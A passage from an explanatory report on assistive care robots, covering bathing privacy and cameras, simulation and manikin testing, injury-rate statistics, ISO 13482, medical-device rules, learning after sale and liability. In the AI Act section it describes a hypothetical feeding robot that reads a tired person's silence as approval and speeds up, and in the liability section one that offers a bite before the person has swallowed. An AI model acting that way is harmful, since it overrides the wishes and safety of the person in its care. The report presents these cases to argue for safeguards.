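- **Areas to avoid.** "Leave my left hip" may be about modesty, pain or a wound. The robot should keep away in every case, without needing to know the reason. A caregiver can wash the area if the person agrees.

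### Nakedness and cameras

The trials of washing tools on people covered only arms and legs. In the recordings by Lakshmipathy and colleagues, the clinicians also washed backs, necks and one face, but the volunteers wore light clothing, and ethics-board restrictions excluded the chest and pelvis. These restrictions protect volunteers, but they also mean that a robot trained on the recordings has no examples for the areas where people may most want privacy and where poor washing can soon lead to sore skin.

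All the RABBIT participants who had been neutral or uneasy about a robot touching them said afterwards that they felt comfortable. This is encouraging, but it applies only to the forearm. Some people might find it easier to have a machine rather than a stranger wash between their legs, while others might find it much worse, and these studies can't show which reaction is more common.

RABBIT and TACTIC both use a camera above the bed, which during a full bath would film a naked person who may be unable to cover themselves. The capacitive tools can follow a limb without taking pictures. The SkinGrip study used cameras only to record the trials and score the cleaning. Erickson and colleagues chose capacitive sensing because cloth blocks a camera's view, but it could also protect privacy.

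A capacitive sensor works only within a short distance, so a person or another sensor must first guide the tool to the right limb. It also can't detect leftover soap, a rash or an early pressure injury. Caregivers often look for rashes and pressure injuries during a wash, so if the robot has no camera, somebody still needs to check the skin.

Caregivers commonly keep a person covered with a towel and expose one part at a time. A robot with a camera on its wrist could photograph just that part, process the pictures on board and delete them straight away. One of the thermal cameras used to train RABBIT produces images of only 24 by 32 pixels, which would reveal far less than a colour photograph. But Madan and colleagues always paired it with a colour camera, so they haven't shown that it would be enough by itself. The care recipient should be able to choose among such designs, and to switch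 the camera off and have a caregiver finish the wash.

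## How care robots are tested and regulated

Developers usually test a care robot on simulated people first, then on a manikin (a life-size dummy), then on healthy volunteers and finally on care recipients. Mistakes do the least harm in the early stages, but tests at those stages are also the least informative about how the robot will perform with care recipients.

### Simulated people

Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019) released *Assistive Gym*, free software that simulates six tasks: feeding, giving a drink, dressing, washing an arm, scratching an itch and lifting an arm back onto a bed. Each run uses a male or female body of average size with one impairment. The impairment can be shaking of the head or arms by up to 20 degrees, joint strength cut to as little as a quarter of normal, or joint range of motion reduced by up to half.

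The robot earns points for progress and loses points for things people tend to dislike, such as spilled food, fast movements and forces above 10 N. These dislikes are called preferences in the software, but every simulated person has the same ones, so the robot learns what its programmers think people want. Excessive force only lowers the score, so there is no firm safety limit.

A year later, the simulated bodies were found to be a poor match for real ones. In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) gave virtual-reality headsets to eight able-bodied people aged 19 to 24, who sat in a real wheelchair or lay on a real bed while simulated robots tried to help them. Each robot had practised for 50,000 runs of 20 seconds, or more than 11 days in total. In early tests with lab members, some robots still failed to bring the washcloth or scratching tool any closer to the person.

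The robots had been trained only on simulated people of two fixed heights who never bent at the waist. The researchers varied the simulated people's height and posture and trained the robots again. The old and new policies scored about the same on simulated people, so those scores alone would not have revealed the fault. With real people, the new policies did significantly better.

A virtual reality headset can't convey touch, so participants could judge whether the washcloth reached their arm but not whether it hurt. The standard for success was also low, since wiping off 30% of the markers on an arm counted as a successful wash.

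*RCareWorld* (2022) simulates a wider range of conditions, with care recipients who have mobility limitations, their caregivers, and homes that vary in accessibility. One policy learned in this simulation also ran on a real setup. This is encouraging for that task, but each further task needs its own check because wet skin and tight sleeves are hard to simulate for different reasons.

### Scoring contact as well as success

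Most tests count how often the robot finishes a task. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also measures how hard the robot presses. Its simulated person has soft tissue that dents and joints that move when pushed. The robot has to touch, push or scrub the forearm, and touch or scrub the upper arm and abdomen.

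To pass the safety check, the robot must finish the task on the right part of the body without exceeding 35 N on the arm or 21 N on the abdomen. These limits are 35% of published forces at which pain begins. The team ran three control methods 140 times each:

| Method | Finished the task | Also passed the safety check | Typical peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| State machine: a language model chooses among scripted movements | 102 (72.9%) | 79 (56.4%) | 19.5 N |
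| VoxPoser: AI models map out where the arm should go | 39 (27.9%) | 39 (27.9%) | 1.5 N |
| π0.5: a general-purpose robot model with no training in care | 1 (0.7%) | 0 | 15.4 N |

VoxPoser was gentle largely because it often pressed too weakly to push or scrub, though it could usually reach the right place. A developer who looked only at force would have ranked it best. π0.5 never touched the right part of the body, but one of its attempts, and only one, still passed the task test.

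The state machine's safety score depends heavily on the force limit. The score would fall to 35.0% if the limit were 20% of the pain force, and rise to 72.1% if the limit were the full pain force. The researchers used their judgment to set the limit between these, at 35% of the pain force. Staying under that limit doesn't guarantee comfort, because a small, hard object can hurt at a lower force.

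Joint movement was a problem as well as force. When the task was to push the forearm, both the state machine and VoxPoser typically moved one of the person's joints to the end of its range, which could injure someone whose real range is smaller than the simulated one.

He and colleagues matched the softness of the simulated forearm and abdomen to measurements from a robot pushing on a manikin, and reused the forearm values for the upper arm. The simulated person is therefore about as soft as a manikin, and a frail person's softness may differ. The benchmark is a good way to reject a bad controller early, but a good score isn't enough to justify a trial on people.

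### Manikins with moving joints

A manikin test involves real motors, cameras and friction. But an ordinary manikin doesn't flinch, stiffen or have spasms, and its joints move the same way every time.

Peiros, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Twins*, built a motorised shoulder and arm for testing care robots. The shoulder joint can rotate in every direction, and the shoulder blade can also move up, down, forwards and back. Software stores the range of motion of an imaginary person. When a robot moves the arm towards the edge of that range, the motors push back, as tight muscles would. Researchers can load another profile to make the shoulder stiffer, and they can measure exactly how far the robot moved the arm past the limit.

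The motorised arm would be a sensible test for a machine like the simulated washing robot that over-rotated a shoulder by about 28 degrees in its worst case. The arm would record such a mistake without anyone being injured. However, its motors produce smaller forces than a real body, to keep the laboratory safe, and it has no skin, so it cannot test for skin tears. Its profiles are also only as realistic as the measurements behind them. Peiros and colleagues want robots to learn from people with conditions such as muscular dystrophy, but someone would still have to measure those people's shoulders to create the profiles.

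### AIREC and the 15 kg manikin

AIREC, a humanoid on a wheeled base at Waseda University in Tokyo, shows that a robot can succeed with a manikin and still be far from use with people. In simulation, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026, *Into My Arms*) trained it to move people, the task that the South Korean nursing home workers rated as their heaviest burden. It learned to lift a person out of bed, carry them to a wheelchair and put them down. The real robot then did this with a medical manikin, without anyone stepping in during the transfer. The team believes no humanoid had done so before.

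The manikin was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg, less than a third of what a typical adult of that height weighs. The robot also replayed a movement recorded in simulation without adjusting to what was happening, and the same recording sometimes worked and sometimes failed.

The policy did react in simulation, where it handled bodies weighing 11 to 33 kg. When the researchers trained it with random shoves of 300 to 500 N to the chest, it learned to hold the person closer. A tighter hold makes a fall less likely but may press harder on fragile ribs, so the hold also needs a force limit.

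Miller and colleagues name two obstacles to lifting people, strength and safety. They calculate that holding a 50 kg person would take about 375 newton metres at each shoulder motor, while AIREC's motors are rated at 220. Stronger motors exist, so this is a matter of engineering. Safety is harder, because nobody can yet certify that a small change in the situation won't make the neural network do something dangerous. The researchers propose touch sensing over the whole body and compliant control with force limits.

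Between 2006 and 2015, Japanese robots moved real people from bed to chair. They followed preset paths while a caregiver lifted the person's legs and made fine adjustments. For now, a robot and caregiver sharing the work this way is closer to practical use than a robot working alone.

### Healthy volunteers and care recipients

Unlike manikins, healthy volunteers can report discomfort, and they are fairly safe to test on because they can pull away. Most trials of dressing and washing robots have not gone beyond healthy volunteers. Volunteers can pretend to have a spasm, but they can't reproduce a contracture or skin that tears easily. They can also usually tell when something hurts, unlike some people who need care.

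Only trials with care recipients can show whether a robot suits them. Long trials at home also expose problems nobody thought to simulate, such as the reflections from Jonathan Ko's forehead that confused a feeding robot's camera. But these trials are hard to run. Peiros and colleagues point out that researchers need an ethics board's approval and willing participants, and struggle to repeat a test exactly or recruit a varied group. Boards and researchers also tend to exclude the people at greatest risk, as the Barcelona feeding trial did. A good result then applies only to the people who took part, and the robot needs a new, closely supervised trial before anyone uses it with those who were excluded.

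### What a trial without injuries can prove

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of injuring someone, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials in a row without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest injury rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a run is the p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The earlier figure of one incident in 25 meals for the Obi feeder comes from this rule of thumb. The Carnegie Mellon study of dressing people while they moved their arms was larger, with 264 trials. If none of them injured anyone, the true injury rate could still be as high as 3/264, or about 1.1% per trial. A feeding robot that injured someone in 1.1% of meals would do so about once a month at three meals a day.

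The table shows how many meals without injury it would take to rule out various rates, at the same level of confidence:

| Rate to rule out, for one person eating three meals a day | Meals needed without an injury | Time needed with 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| One injury a month | About 270 | 3 days |
| One injury a year | 3,285 | 5 weeks |
| One injury in ten years | 32,850 | 1 year |

A year-long trial with 30 people is expensive but possible. None of the feeding trials described so far comes close to it.

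For the dressing study, even 1.1% is too optimistic. Only 168 of the 264 trials used the new policy, which raises the figure to 1.8%. The trials also weren't independent, because they involved only 12 people. If the danger comes from something about a person, such as a stiff elbow, then 20 safe trials with someone who has a flexible elbow add very little evidence of safety. If we count people instead of trials, finding no injuries among 12 people is compatible with up to 22% of similar people being at risk. All 12 were between 21 and 39, so the study doesn't set any upper limit on the risk to a frail person of 85.

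A low error rate can also make a robot seem safer than it is. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will still make 100 mistakes a day. Most mistakes are harmless, such as missing a piece of melon. But if one mistake in 1,000 caused an injury, that robot would injure someone every ten days on average.

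Developers can learn about safety without waiting for injuries by recording near misses, such as each time the force comes close to the limit. They can also test each safeguard separately by deliberately causing faults, such as covering a camera or unplugging a sensor. If breakaway fork holders snapped correctly in all 500 bench tests, their failure rate would probably be below 0.6%. This estimate assumes the test results are independent, which is a safer assumption here than in trials with people, provided the team tests many holders instead of reusing one.

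### ISO 13482

ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), is the main international standard for robots that help people in daily life. It covers mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people, but excludes robots that are medical devices. It describes the hazards of each type, including those of physical contact, and how to reduce them. According to the standard, no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from collisions existed when it was published.

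BSI, the UK's standards body, says on its page *ISO/PWI 13482* that the standard needed revising because few such robots were in use in 2014, so the first edition paid too little attention to the hazards of each type. BSI also says the first edition didn't fully reflect which robot parts manufacturers could buy. Taking the available parts into account should make the requirements more realistic, but their availability would be a poor reason to accept a weaker safeguard for someone who can't pull away.

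The second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also excludes medical applications. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and its catalogue still listed the document as a draft in June 2026. Intertek, a testing company, refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026" on an undated webinar page, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. This suggests that the edition has been published or soon will be, but it isn't confirmation from ISO. Manufacturers should check the catalogue before relying on either edition.

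Because of the exclusion, a feeding robot sold to people with paralysis may fall outside the standard that seems to fit it best. Medical robots have their own standards, including IEC 80601-2-78, which covers robots that compensate for or alleviate an impairment through physical contact.

Standards are generally voluntary, and research robots don't need a certificate. An ethics board reviews the plan for a trial, but the research team usually decides which standards apply and whether the robot meets them. As a result, safety limits vary widely, from 15 to 120 N for the emergency stops on the dressing robots described earlier.

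Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision leaves the hardest problems unsolved. Lee argues that safety "is not a fixed property of the machine alone" because a robot and a person affect each other. When being dressed, for example, a person who is nervous about the robot may tense an arm, which makes the sleeve stick. The robot then pulls harder, and the person becomes more tense.

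Lee's main complaint is that the revised standard identifies such hazards but sets no binding criteria or test methods for them, and has no means of enforcement. The complaint about enforcement is a little unfair, because that is the job of governments, not ISO. The lack of test methods is more serious, since two manufacturers could both report that they had considered nervous users without either having tested its robot with one.

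Lee also asks whose body and behaviour should count as normal, and objects that older people have no systematic role in the groups that write the standard. The industrial pain limits illustrate the problem, since they came from tests on healthy adults. Even so, limits on a robot's maximum force should stay in place while better tests are developed, because force is easy to measure and the limits protect a nervous person as well as a calm one.

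### When a care robot is a medical device

How a care robot is regulated depends mainly on what the manufacturer says it is for. The same robot arm could be a household machine if the company sells it for carrying cups, and a medical device if the company sells it for feeding people who can't use their arms.

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to treat or relieve a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a category called "daily activity assist device" for medical devices that help people with eating, dressing, grooming and similar tasks. These devices are in Class I, the lowest risk class, and normally go on sale without FDA review. The manufacturer must still register, record complaints and report serious injuries.

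The FDA wrote this category for adapted utensils and similar aids. New products in it are exempt from review unless they use a fundamentally different technology from existing ones. A simple feeder that stops at a preset point might be exempt, but a robot that finds the mouth with a camera, puts a fork inside and learns from the result might not be. The robot's manufacturer would be wise to ask the FDA before selling it.

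The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines medical devices to explicitly include products intended for the "alleviation of, or compensation for, an injury or disability". A robot sold to feed, wash or dress disabled people fits that definition well, but one sold for general household help may not. Powered wheelchairs and patient hoists are usually in Class I, and many care robots probably would be too. Manufacturers of most Class I devices assess their own products and declare that they comply, without an independent body checking first. They still need clinical evidence and a system for following up problems after sale.

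A robot that puts a fork in someone's mouth may get less outside scrutiny before sale than people expect. Inspectors can investigate later, when people are already using it.

### Robots that keep learning after sale

A certificate applies to the robot as it was when someone assessed it. If the robot then learns, its behaviour can move away from what the assessor saw. Three EU laws deal with this, and their dates are close together:

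| Law | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | To products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 in the original law; from 2 August 2028 under the "digital omnibus", amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 |

The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. Genorma's *prEN ISO 13482* lists the European version of ISO 13482 under both laws, so the standard could become a recognised way to meet some of their requirements. A medical robot that is also a machine must also meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than the medical ones.

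Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must consider how a robot's behaviour may foreseeably develop after sale. Learning must not take the robot beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. If software performs a safety function, the robot must record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the data are kept for a year. The robot should also communicate what it is about to do in a way its users understand, which participants in feeding studies also asked for.

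Under the strictest rule, an independent body must assess a machine learning system before sale if the system performs a safety function and its behaviour can evolve. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned preferences separate from safety limits. If a robot learns how fast someone likes the spoon to move, but fixed code enforces the maximum force, the learning part doesn't perform the safety function. If the robot instead relies on a network to predict dangerous forces, and that network keeps learning, the network probably does perform a safety function. It is less clear whether the rule covers a network that was trained in a factory and no longer changes.

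The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in a regulated product as high-risk if the product needs an independent assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. Oddly, a Class I medical robot may escape the high-risk rules because its manufacturer can assess it alone, while a household robot with a learning safety system may fall under them.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, logs, human oversight and protection against feedback loops. A care robot could easily create such a loop. Suppose it feeds someone too fast, and they are too tired to object. If it takes their silence as approval, it will keep that pace or speed up, and they will have even less chance to object.

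Manufacturers don't need a new assessment for every learned setting. Under the AI Act, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification. The FDA has a similar arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan, for devices it reviews. Under either system, a feeding robot's documents could state that the pause between bites may vary from 5 to 100 seconds and describe how the manufacturer tested that range. A clinician could then set a narrower range for each person.

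### Reported injuries and recalls

There are few public records of accidents involving care robots. Fairman found no adverse events for Obi in the major regulatory databases, and robots that wash or dress people have never been recalled because none is on general sale. Accidents during research, such as the two times FEAST's arm fell, normally appear in papers rather than product databases.

Peiros and colleagues cite research that lists broken bones and damage to skin and soft tissue as known risks of lower-limb exoskeletons, which are motorised frames that move a person's legs. Like dressing robots, exoskeletons apply force to limbs that may be stiff, fragile or numb. This shows that the danger isn't just theoretical, though it doesn't give an injury rate for care robots.

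Reporting rules also miss some harm. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, generally within 30 days of learning about them. Hospitals and nursing homes have their own reporting duties, but someone using a feeding robot at home doesn't have to report anything. If that person gets pneumonia a week after food enters their lungs, people may not connect the illness with the robot. Good logs would help people trace such cases, as long as the care recipient has agreed to what the robot records.

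### Who is liable for a learned setting

In the earlier case, a robot misreads a few impatient answers and offers the next bite before the person has swallowed. If the person chokes, several parties may have contributed. The manufacturer allowed the setting, a clinician may have approved the range, and a caregiver may have left the room.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product, and a court judging whether a robot was defective must consider the robot's ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer can still be liable for a dangerous setting that didn't exist at the time of sale if the defect came from software within its control.

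In the choking example, the manufacturer would have a weak defence if the robot had no minimum pause or ignored coughing. Its defence would be stronger if the robot enforced a suitable minimum and a caregiver overrode it against clear instructions. The caregiver or their employer might then be liable under national negligence law. If the clinician had set the wrong range, the claim might be against the clinician or the hospital.

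Such a case could depend on evidence of what the robot learned, when it changed the setting and who approved the change. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if it doesn't. A plain list of changes like the one suggested for FEAST would therefore protect the manufacturer as well as the care recipient.

In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law. An injured person would usually argue that the design was defective, that the warnings were inadequate or that someone was negligent. Courts have had little opportunity to apply these ideas to a setting that a care robot learned from its user. The person's choice may also matter, especially if they asked for a faster pace after a clinician had explained the danger. But a preference the robot merely inferred is weak evidence that anyone accepted a risk, because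 choosing the quicker of two spoon movements doesn't mean agreeing to a greater chance of choking.
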